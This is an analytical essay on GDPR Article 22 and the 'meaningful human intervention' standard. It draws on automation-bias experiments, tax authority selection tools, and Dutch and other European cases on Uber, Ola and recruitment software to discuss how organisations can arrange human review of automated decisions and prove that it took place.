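Careless reviews can also hide a skewed selection. The official who confirmed 90% of the flags would record 900 corrections, and the tool would appear to be right 90% of the time when the true figure was 30%. A new model trained on those records would learn to flag the same people. *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026) describes how predictive models in general rely on historical data that reflect earlier selective checks and discrimination.

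### Which knowledge exposes which error

The wrong corrections and the skewed selection in the example call for different knowledge, and selection tools can go wrong in other ways too.

| Type of error | Example | Knowledge that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | An employer reported the wrong salary | Facts from outside the system, such as a payslip |
| Unusual circumstances | An accident caused very high medical costs in one year | Facts from the taxpayer, and room to take them into account |
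| Bad rule | A rule flags every large deduction, though most are correct | What the rule assumes, and how often its flags lead to corrections |
| Skewed selection | 60% of wrong flags fall on 20% of filers | The selection criteria, totals by group and a random sample |
| Outdated model | Nobody has adjusted a threshold since the tax rules changed | The current law, the date and basis of the criteria, and correction rates over time |

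An official who investigates a case thoroughly can deal with wrong input and unusual circumstances without understanding the tool. If the selection rule is bad, the same official will still get most individual results right but may not realise that the rule keeps creating needless work. Someone has to compare cases to see that. An official who knows why each return was selected may notice that one reason almost never leads to a useful finding. The AP wants the tax authority to have a procedure for collecting and following up employees' reports of such problems, along with complaints from the public.

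Almost 40% of the tools predate 2018, so some of their criteria may be outdated. An official who knows current tax law may recognise an obsolete threshold immediately, but only if they know the tool uses it. A data scientist could see the correction rate fall year after year without knowing that a change in the law was the reason.

Addressing skewed selection is still the responsibility of whoever has the overall selection figures, but an official who learns that a tool selects one group too often should stop treating its flag as a neutral reason for suspicion.

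### Simple rules and machine learning

More than a quarter of the tax authority's tools have at most five selection rules. For these, an official can learn from one sentence in the file why a return was flagged. If a rule compares the return with an employer's or a bank's figures, the official also needs to see both sets of figures and remember that the employer may be wrong. The AP thinks the authority can normally justify such comparisons. If a rule selects amounts above a threshold because large amounts are supposedly risky, the official needs to know how often that is true. The AP would accept such a threshold only if statistical analysis supports it.

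Fewer than 10% of the tools have more than 100 rules, and even for these, officials can learn which rule applied to the file in front of them. A bigger obstacle is that for more than a quarter of the tools, the authority did not know or did not report the number of rules. It cannot give officials a reliable outline of a tool if it has not listed what the tool contains.

Some of the few tools that involve machine learning may be easier to explain than one might expect. The AP counts a tool as involving machine learning if machine learning helped to set its criteria or their weights, so the result could still be a readable rule with a threshold that an algorithm chose. The official can read such a rule but cannot tell from it why the threshold is €2,000 rather than €2,500.

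When a model combines many factors in each prediction, there may be no single assumption to check. The official can know the main factors, but a high score may come from a combination that is harmless in this case, so the practical response is to check the whole return, or at least every item that could have raised the score. The authority has to find bad or outdated combinations in the results, because reading the model will not reveal them the way reading a rule might. The AP also wants a statistical or legal basis for each selection criterion separately, which will be difficult to provide for factors that only matter together.

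### Fixed entitlements and discretionary judgments

The invented example assumes that every return is either right or wrong. That assumption suits a deduction for medical costs, because two competent officials with the same papers should reach the same amount whether or not they know why the tool flagged the return.

Other decisions leave more to the official's judgment. For example, if the receipts show that the taxpayer claimed too much, the official has to judge whether this was carelessness or a deliberate attempt to pay less. Receipts don't show intent, so two conscientious officials may disagree. The flag is more dangerous here because "high risk" can sound like evidence about the taxpayer's honesty. An official who knows only that the tool rated this person a risk may find deliberate intent a little easier to believe. The label is much less persuasive if the official knows that the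 tool picked the return because the taxpayer had just bought a first home.

The authority also cannot calculate an error rate for judgments about intent, as it can for deductions, because nobody has a list of the right answers. It can compare how officials judged similar mistakes by different groups of taxpayers, and check whether they found intent more often in flagged returns than in randomly selected ones with the same mistake. If they did, the flag would probably be influencing a judgment that should depend on what the taxpayer did.

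## Arranging the review so that the reviewer does not simply follow the system

A tax official can know why the software flagged a return, have the receipts, and still correct the return mainly because the software flagged it. Researchers study this deference by giving people software that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Their results fit poorly with the system reading, which assumes that people who understand a tool will notice its mistakes. The case reading has better support, though the best evidence for it comes from a single American county.

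### Professionals who knew the system was biased

The most relevant recent test comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The Commission published the full report, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, in January 2025. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to pay back. Each professional earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

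Some professionals decided without recommendations. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told everyone who used the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much weight the model gave each characteristic and how it graded each applicant on it. This gave the professionals a good deal of knowledge about the system, probably more than many tax officials have about their selection tools.

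The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those who used the generic model discriminated against them.

Knowing about a bias does not seem to give people a reason to resist it. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the model, so some may have understood the warning and followed the model anyway for the money. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. A tax official whose manager counts corrections is in a similar position.

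The warning about bias may still have made people follow the generic model less, because no group used that model without it. The professionals also didn't follow either model closely. When a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They saw only information about the applicants that the generic model had also used, so someone who suspected it of underrating a woman had no reference or work sample to check.

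### Transparent models and explanations

Doubts about transparency go back to a series of experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). People recruited online predicted the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions for ordinary ones, but only some could see the model's formula. Near the end, they saw an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were.

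People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and another with 750 participants and prices closer to the American average had the same result.

In these experiments, the participants who saw a simple two-factor formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but seeing the formula made them worse at recognising when an output might be wrong. The British regulator, the ICO, counts both abilities as part of interpretability.

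Everyone's screen showed the single bedroom that exposed the mistake. The researchers suspected that people overlooked it because the formula gave them so much to look at, and two further experiments support this. In one, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the other, half of 800 people saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more than people without the message, and the formula again made no significant difference.

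That message also gives the reviewer some knowledge about the system, because it points to a case the model may handle badly. But it concerns one apartment and takes a few seconds to read. A similar message would help the official whose taxpayer has a protected address. It would say that the address field is blank and that the tool treats blanks as suspicious.

The EDPS recommends explaining each output separately, which might avoid the overload. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) were sceptical of the studies that favoured such explanations. The software in those studies was more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people agree with it improved their results, though the software alone would have done better still.

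Bansal and colleagues therefore used software that was about as accurate as people. In their experiments, 1,626 online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw the software's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer.

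On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which is not a significant difference. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the software's mistakes there without help.

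Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the software's confidence was low. People then agreed with those answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, because doubting an answer didn't necessarily lead them to the right one.

An explanation of this kind is an argument for the software's answer, so it is not surprising that it persuades people. Language models can now write such arguments fluently for almost any output, which probably makes the problem worse.

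### Screeners who knew the facts

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk in each case from 1 to 20. A fault fed the tool wrong data in some cases, so workers saw wrong scores without knowing it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

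The workers often did not follow wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, since more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

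The tool gave the workers no explanation of its scores, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this helped. They add that showing the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, or led workers to trust the display and stop looking at the records.

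This is the strongest evidence for the case reading, but the workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a case was labelled as having one of the highest scores, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with this label, and still investigated 57% of those given it by mistake. A wrong flag on a tax return resembles a score that is too high, so tax officials face the task that the hotline workers did less well. Hotline workers also have a better reason than tax officials to err on the side of caution, since missing an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

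The fault also did not affect cases at random, most of the errors in the scores were small, and the study used the tool's own recalculated score as the correct one. The results show that experienced people with access to the facts can resist wrong scores, but not how much the facts and the experience each contributed.

### How a score changes what people weigh

A score can influence someone who does not follow it. Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 2,140 people without professional training made simulated decisions, such as whether to release defendants before trial. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, adds that people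 do this without realising it and that studies with judges and law students suggest the same effect.

This is a problem for the case reading, especially when the official has to judge a taxpayer's intent. A letter about a long illness is independent evidence, but the official may give it less weight after seeing the words "high risk".

### How far the experiments carry over to trained officials

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who earned a few dollars for a short online task. Tax officials know the law, have to answer for their decisions, and can write to the taxpayer, which no participant in an apartment-price experiment could do. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts making serious decisions.

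But offices also have quotas and managers that laboratories lack, and expertise doesn't reliably keep people from following the system. Green cites a study in which London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were experienced too, although their task, predicting how quickly a stranger could do sums, was not much like their normal work.

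It seems reasonable to expect that reviewers in a tax office will also hold on to their first impressions and be persuaded by explanations even when they are wrong. The effects are probably not the same size as in the experiments, though. The experiments are most informative about reviewers who must predict something from the data on a screen, such as whether a borrower will repay, and least informative about officials who check whether a receipt exists.

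### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and draws a more radical conclusion from this research. Green argues that rules requiring human oversight do harm because they legitimise flawed software. The rules depend on people catching the software's errors, which most of the evidence suggests they can't do. They give politicians and the public a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, they shift the blame from the managers who bought the system to the employees who operate it.

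Green argues that the wording of Article 22 excludes any decision with even nominal human involvement, which encourages organisations to add an employee who approves everything. Green is equally doubtful about "meaningful" oversight, and argues that if an algorithm is so unreliable that employees must keep overruling it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to publish a justification, including evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain approval through a democratic process.

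One of Green's examples is relevant to the idea that a reviewer who fully reassesses a case does not need to know how the system works. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany decisions that judges would have made anyway. This is a good objection to a credit score that employees are supposed to disregard, but not to a selection tool.

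The Allegheny County study is the most obvious reply to Green, who mentions it but sets it against other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgments worse. Both findings can be true if the outcome depends on what the experts can see and how they work. That is a reason to arrange reviews well, but it also supports Green's demand that agencies show in advance that their arrangement works.

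European regulators would also reject Green's reading of Article 22, because under the 2018 guidelines, which Green cites, token human involvement is not enough. The loophole is therefore smaller in law than Green suggests, though it remains in practice wherever nobody checks whether the involvement is more than token.

A further reply is that most of Green's evidence concerns accuracy, while human review also exists so that people can take part in decisions about them. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the software can still listen to a taxpayer who had an accident last year. Green could answer that listening is worth little if the reviewer follows the score anyway.

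Regulators and officials have accepted part of the criticism. The AP repeats a warning from Green and another researcher, Wagner, at a 2024 event that human intervention can be a plaster on a process that is already broken. It wants the organisation, not the individual reviewer, to be ultimately responsible. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the Joint Research Centre's full report, concludes that oversight by individuals is not enough and calls for technical, organisational and policy measures around it. These regulators and officials would add such measures to human review, whereas Green would keep the software out of use until somebody had shown that the review works.

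### What the evidence implies for the two readings

None of these studies compared a group given knowledge of the system with a group given independent facts. The hotline workers had facts but no explanation, while the recruiters and bankers had an explanation but no further facts. The hotline workers resisted errors better, but their job and incentives were also different.

With that caution, the evidence favours the case reading, but only on the question of what helps people disagree with software. Someone who has read the family's records has grounds for a different answer. The strictest system reading, which requires an official to know a tool's "precise working", has the least support, because people who saw the whole formula overlooked a mistake that others noticed. But information about the system helped when it was brief and concerned the case at hand, as with the message about bathrooms.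 That fits the AP's later requirement that officials understand the tool in outline.

The experiments cannot settle the legal dispute, however. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer should be competent whether or not experiments show that competence reduces deference, and knowledge of the system has other uses, such as recognising that it selected a file partly because of nationality. But if a controller is accused of letting its employees follow the software, the experiments undermine a defence that rests only on having explained the software to them.

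### Deciding before seeing the output

An official who writes down a provisional judgment before seeing the system's output can then compare the two. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can accept advice. The AP suggests it as a way to test whether reviewers have enough room to use their own judgment.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the technique in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide before seeing the software's advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Overall, people in these groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who received advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced this error, so a tax authority should expect complaints from its officials.

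The method suits a loan application better than a flagged tax return, because a bank employee can assess an applicant without knowing anything about the software's output.

In a pilot study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated the price of each apartment before they saw a model's prediction for it. Those who knew the model's simple formula from earlier apartments made first estimates that were closer to the model's, apparently because they had learned to estimate prices the way the model did. An official who knows a tool's rules well may likewise write down the answer the tool would give and mistake it for an independent opinion.

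Knowledge of how the system works and knowledge of the facts can interfere with each other. One solution is for the reviewer to record the facts before giving a verdict, for example which receipts the taxpayer sent, for what amounts and for what care. A reviewer who expects an error may still search more suspiciously, but will find it harder to record a valid €300 receipt as missing than to call a claim "probably wrong" on a vague impression.

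### Hiding the score or showing reasons instead

The simplest way to stop a score from influencing a reviewer is not to show it. A tax authority loses little by hiding the score, because the official doesn't need it once the file is on their desk. A bank loses more, because an employee who never sees the score cannot use whatever is accurate in it. The bank could instead show the score after the employee has recorded a first judgment.

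The AP also suggests giving reasons without a number, such as "risk of burglary" or "risk of vandalism", instead of a general risk score. With a specific reason, the reviewer knows what to check. The AP also warns that a red score may suggest fraud where there is none. But Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that reasons can persuade reviewers as well as inform them. It may therefore be safer to phrase the reason as a task. "Compare the mortgage interest with the bank's figure" gives the reviewer the same information as "mortgage interest probably too high", without the conclusion. This advice is an inference from the experiments, none of which compared the two wordings.

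The AP points out that too little data makes a good decision difficult and too much overwhelms the reviewer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding a model's internal workings until the user asks for them. That seems sensible for officials too, as long as they can see the workings with one click instead of having to ask another department.

### Random files and enough time

The AP suggests that the reviewer's files include some people whom the algorithm did not select, so that the reviewer cannot blindly trust the selection. In the earlier example, a tool flags 13,500 of 100,000 tax returns, about 30% of them correctly, and misses 1,000 errors. If 20 of every 100 returns an official reviews are unflagged, about 24 of the 100 will contain an error, instead of about 30.

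Mixing random files with the flagged ones hardly changes how suspicious the official should be of an average file, but it means the official can't assume that the software found something in every file. This works only if the official cannot tell which files the software picked, so the reason for a flag has to stay hidden during the first look. The drawbacks are about six undetected errors per hundred files, and questions for some people whose returns are almost certainly correct. The authority could limit these drawbacks by using fewer random files, or by writing to these taxpayers only when something in the return looks wrong.

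Giving reviewers enough time is more expensive. Spending half an hour on each of the 13,500 flagged returns would take 6,750 hours, or roughly a year's work for four officials, while spending five minutes on each would take 1,125 hours. The AP sets no minimum because the right amount of time depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. It cites a social network whose moderators typically had a few seconds for each item as an example of what to avoid.

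De-Arteaga and colleagues review research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance on software. More time does not help much, though, if the official has no further documents to read and may not contact anyone. If officials have to do extra work only when they disagree with the tool, agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish a case. An authority can avoid this by setting the time for each case according to what is at stake for the taxpayer, whatever the official concludes.

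### Freedom to overrule the system

Reviewers can have formal authority and still be afraid to use it. The AP describes a profiling tool in Polish employment offices, where employees were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The employees rarely overrode the tool.

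Allegheny County also made it harder to disagree with the system, but to a lesser degree. Workers needed approval to reject the highest scores, and they still did so in about a third of these cases. Requiring approval evidently doesn't stop people from disagreeing, although it makes agreeing the easier choice.

Someone should still examine what reviewers do. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found less automation bias among people who had to answer to others for their decisions. In Poland, employees expected to answer only for disagreeing with the system. An authority could instead ask for a short reason in every case, so that an official has to name the missing receipt when confirming a flag and the valid one when rejecting it. The AP also thinks reviewers should not be punished for a mistake, though it accepts that wrong decisions may have consequences. Officials will probably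 judge the policy by what happens to the first colleague who wrongly overrules the tool.

### Training

Telling officials about automation bias is easy, and the AP wants training to cover it, but this is unlikely to be enough. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to check the system's output.

Practice without the tool may be more useful. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had learned to decide without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers who started later would have resisted errors as well. Until that is known, it seems wise to let new tax officials handle ordinary returns on their own before they see any flags. Regularly deciding some cases without the algorithm, as the AP suggests for reviewers, would help them keep the skill.

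The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and they complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A tax authority can give such feedback on deductions by having a second official check the receipts. A bank has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

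When guidance lists good reasons to override the tool, reviewers can easily treat them as the only permitted reasons, so the training should include cases that the list does not cover.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject software when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In the New York experiments, participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them. The recruiters and bankers earned less by departing from both models, and they overrode the fair one partly to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. According to Green, judges in several American jurisdictions have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

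Whether a reviewer trusts the system too much or too little may depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns tasks with a truth to discover, such as flying or medical diagnosis, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions about the future, often about what people will do. If that pattern holds, an official checking a deduction is more likely to trust the tool too much, and a banker predicting repayment too little.

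Article 22 does not protect against this second failure, because an official who wrongly dismisses a flag has still made a human decision. But the authority also has to tax people equally, and measures against deference can make officials too sceptical. Someone who has written down a first judgment may defend it against good evidence, and someone who has heard a lot about the tool's mistakes may ignore its flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged returns, an official who cleared every one would wrongly correct no one and could hardly be said to follow the software, but would miss all 300 errors.

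## Showing that the review was real

Suppose a taxpayer complains that nobody looked at the receipts before the tax authority corrected the return. The official remembers reading them, but the file contains only the flag, the new amount and the official's name, so the authority cannot show that the review took place, however careful it was.

The GDPR requires the controller to be able to show that the review was real. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the basic principles of data protection, including lawfulness, and for demonstrating that it does. Article 24 extends this to the whole regulation, requiring the controller to take measures to ensure and prove compliance and to keep those measures up to date. Two courts in Amsterdam judged the same team of human reviewers and disagreed, which shows how much this proof matters.

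### Uber's fraud team in two courts

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that the software only raised the suspicion. It said that a specialised team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and that two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq's summary, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The case digest in WageIndicator's *March 2021* gives the same main reason, that two employees took the final decision.

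The district court had only Uber's description of how the team was supposed to work. As described, the review was better than many tax offices could offer. *Uber judgment*, an account by another law firm, BDK Advokati, reports that the protocols told the employees to analyse facts and circumstances beyond what the software had supplied.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati reports that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced these decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Uber said its risk team in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures showing that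 the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and then decided their cases based on those conversations. Turner (2023), a lawyer who assisted the drivers, stresses that this was a finding on the facts. The court did not hold that a team like Uber's could never be enough.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and nobody disputed this. The court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough.

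Contact with the driver therefore mattered a great deal. Neither BDK Advokati nor WageIndicator reports that the court based its finding on the employees' qualifications, or on whether they understood the fraud software. BDK Advokati repeats the requirement that a reviewer be authorised and competent to change the decision, but only in its own comment on the case. The fourth driver's case gives some support to the reading that a reviewer must know the facts of the case, because an interview can bring out facts that the software does not have, and the interview was enough without any evidence of what the interviewer knew about the software. This support is limited because an interviewer may already have decided, and the court was judging whether intervention was plausible, not how good it was. The case also does not show that a reviewer must always speak to the person. An official who finds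 a valid receipt in the archive can clear the taxpayer without a conversation.

A parallel judgment about Ola shows that evidence of a review can also concern the wrong step. Ola's software gave drivers a fraud probability score, which labelled them suspicious or not. Zwenne (2024), in *Actualiteiten AVG & UAVG*, points out that the court treated the score as the automated decision, not any measure Ola might take later. Whether Ola took further measures depended on the score. Even a perfect record of a human reviewing the later measure would not have shown that a human had reviewed the score.

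### Who has to prove what

The two courts differed partly in how much they expected Uber to show. In the passage of the appeal judgment that Zwenne quotes, the drivers have to assert, and if necessary prove, that the decisions were solely automated. But because most of the relevant information was in Uber's hands, the company had a heavier duty than usual to substantiate its denial. The court found that three drivers had argued their case well enough and that Uber had not answered it well enough. (WageIndicator's summary of the appeal ends by saying that every decision involved meaningful human intervention. That contradicts both this passage and the reasons in the summary itself.)

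This falls short of a full reversal of the burden of proof. Three weeks earlier, the Amsterdam District Court had gone further in a case against Facebook. It held that the GDPR departs from the ordinary Dutch rule that whoever asserts something must prove it, and instead requires the controller to prove that its processing is lawful. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), relying on the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, similarly argues that a decision counts as solely automated unless the controller can show that a human specifically and materially intervened in it.

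The approaches lead to different results when a controller gives a detailed account of its review that the driver cannot refute and nobody can confirm. The driver would probably lose under the appeal court's approach, and the controller under Sarra's. The Facebook case was about informing users, so it does not settle the matter for Article 22. A controller that cannot predict which approach a court will take should keep enough evidence to meet the stricter one.

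Sarra's version, as Mike reports it, requires the human to have intervened in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this requirement goes too far. An official who checks the receipts and finds that the flag was right would not count as having intervened, because the outcome is the same. It makes more sense to ask whether the official would have reached a different result if the receipts had been in order.

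Drivers who challenge a decision may need information about the system's logic to show that the decision was solely automated. But Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the appeal court confined the right to this information to solely automated decisions. The fourth driver's request failed for this reason. Metikoš prefers the broader approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch approach, the main safeguard for drivers is the controller's heavier duty to substantiate its denial.

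Regulators need evidence too. In a case about sensors that detected mobile phones in the centre of Enschede, the AP argued that the supplier's staff could identify the phones' owners by watching who walked past. In February 2024 the district court of Overijssel found that the AP had not sufficiently investigated whether this was realistic. The dispute was about whether the data were personal, a question that comes before the controller's duty to demonstrate compliance. Still, a regulator that accuses an organisation of a sham review would be unwise to rely on the general observation that people tend to follow a computer's advice.

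### What other authorities looked at

In May 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority examined a university's plan to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and calculated how likely each was to be cheating. Professors would decide whether to investigate. Mike reports that the authority did not accept this as a safeguard, because the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and no criteria for their decisions, and might routinely confirm the system's results.

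This supports the system reading more than the Uber ruling does, since guidance on what a score means is knowledge about the system. It is also easy to prove whether the university had written guidance, and the authority could establish this before any student had sat an exam. But guidance only shows that professors could have reviewed the scores properly, and Uber had protocols as well.

The Spanish authority, the AEPD, has twice accepted that employees were really making the decisions. In January 2021 it found that the bank CaixaBank was not taking solely automated decisions, because its employees used independent judgment on credit and prices after seeing customers' profiles. It still fined the bank €6 million for failings in transparency and consent. In 2022 it accepted that employees of the dating app Grindr analysed the software's signals before they removed content or blocked accounts.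 Mike doubts that the same reasoning would be enough today for a service that moderates millions of items a day. At that volume, a service that says its employees analyse the signals also needs to show how many employees do this and how long they spend on each signal.

The Italian authority, the Garante, has fined the Glovo-owned delivery company Foodinho twice. The first fine, €2.6 million in 2021, was imposed partly because Foodinho's software rated riders and affected which shifts they could get, while riders had no proper procedure for reaching a human or contesting the result. The second, €5 million in November 2024, followed an investigation that began when a rider died in a road accident and the company's system sent a message deactivating his account. Anyone at Foodinho who had heard about the accident could have stopped that message without knowing anything about the software. Both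 decisions mainly concern missing safeguards and give little guidance on how a controller should prove that an existing review is genuine.

### The fine of August 2026

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 has the same limitation. On 21 August 2026 the AP announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) dates the decision to 17 August. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, submitted to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The AP took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

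The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Uber has ended the violations but appealed the fine, and no court has given a final judgment.

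European regulators may fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land, a trade publication, calculates that the maximum for Uber was roughly €1.78 billion, based on 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and that the AP imposed a little under half of it. The AP has not published how the fine is divided between the automated decisions and the lack of information.

The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says these decisions were automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The fine, as published, therefore concerns deactivations that nobody reviewed. The AP did not have to decide whether a reviewer knew enough about the software or about the driver, so the fine does not support either view of what a reviewer must know.

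The timing of a review matters. In the 2023 case, the fraud team's investigation was supposed to come after a temporary block. Even a thorough investigation then could not have made the block a human decision, just as an official's later check cannot undo a frozen housing allowance. A controller's records therefore have to show when the reviewer acted and what they did.

A controller may need those records for years, since some of the incidents behind the fine were about eight years old when the AP decided. But the GDPR does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer than necessary, so a tax authority cannot store every receipt indefinitely in case someone asks about the review. It could keep a short record for each file until the time for legal claims has passed, and keep overall statistics, which need not identify anyone, for longer.

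### Recruiters who looked only at the best candidates

The best recent evidence on reviews that exist but are hard to prove comes from the UK, where the regulator, the ICO, examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. UK law now expressly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU regulators apply a similar test, though British findings do not bind them.

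Most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

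In the ICO's case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could have read all the candidates' answers. A manager may meaningfully review one application and not the next, despite having the same training and access for both.

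An organisation can easily miss this if it measures only averages. Suppose 200 people apply, and the manager spends ten minutes on each of the 40 green candidates and five seconds on each of the other 160. The average is about two minutes per candidate, which may look reasonable for a first selection, although four out of five candidates got almost no attention. The employer would see the problem if it calculated the average separately for each colour.

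Some employers had involved managers and psychologists in designing the scoring model. The ICO did not count this as human involvement in the decisions, because it happened long before anyone applied. The ICO also gives an example that would count as human involvement, in which a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, has other material such as CVs, and then decides about each candidate. The recruiter in this example has to weigh up the tool's recommendations, but the ICO does not mention any technical knowledge of how the tool produces them.

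EU employers may soon have to answer similar questions. The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same subject at the same time.

### Reasons, times and logs

These cases suggest what evidence a controller should collect, although none gives a complete list. The appeal court wanted to know what the fraud team had done in particular cases. For a flagged tax return, the most useful record is probably a sentence or two that the official writes when deciding, such as "Receipts for €1,200 of the €4,000 claimed; asked for the rest on 3 March; taxpayer replied that they were lost."

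Asking officials to record a reason in every file helps keep them from deferring to the tool, and it also creates evidence that they reviewed the case. The files in which the official agreed with the tool matter most in a challenge, because a taxpayer whose return an official cleared has nothing to complain about. An authority that records reasons only for overturned flags can prove that its officials sometimes think for themselves, but it has no evidence that they did so for the taxpayers whose returns they corrected.

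The official's sentence has to contain something that did not come from the tool. "High medical costs for the income" only repeats the reason for the flag, and an official could write it without opening the file. Repeated wording is also worth checking for, though many cases really are alike, and officials will describe twenty missing receipts in similar words. If software drafts the reasons for officials to approve, the text is little evidence of what the official did.

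Access logs are harder to fake. They can show that an official opened the receipts and looked up the taxpayer's earlier letters before entering a decision. If officials are meant to record the facts before they see the reason for the flag, the log can also show whether they did. Uber might have met at least part of the court's objection by listing its team's messages and calls with drivers and stating how many drivers the team cleared after hearing from them.

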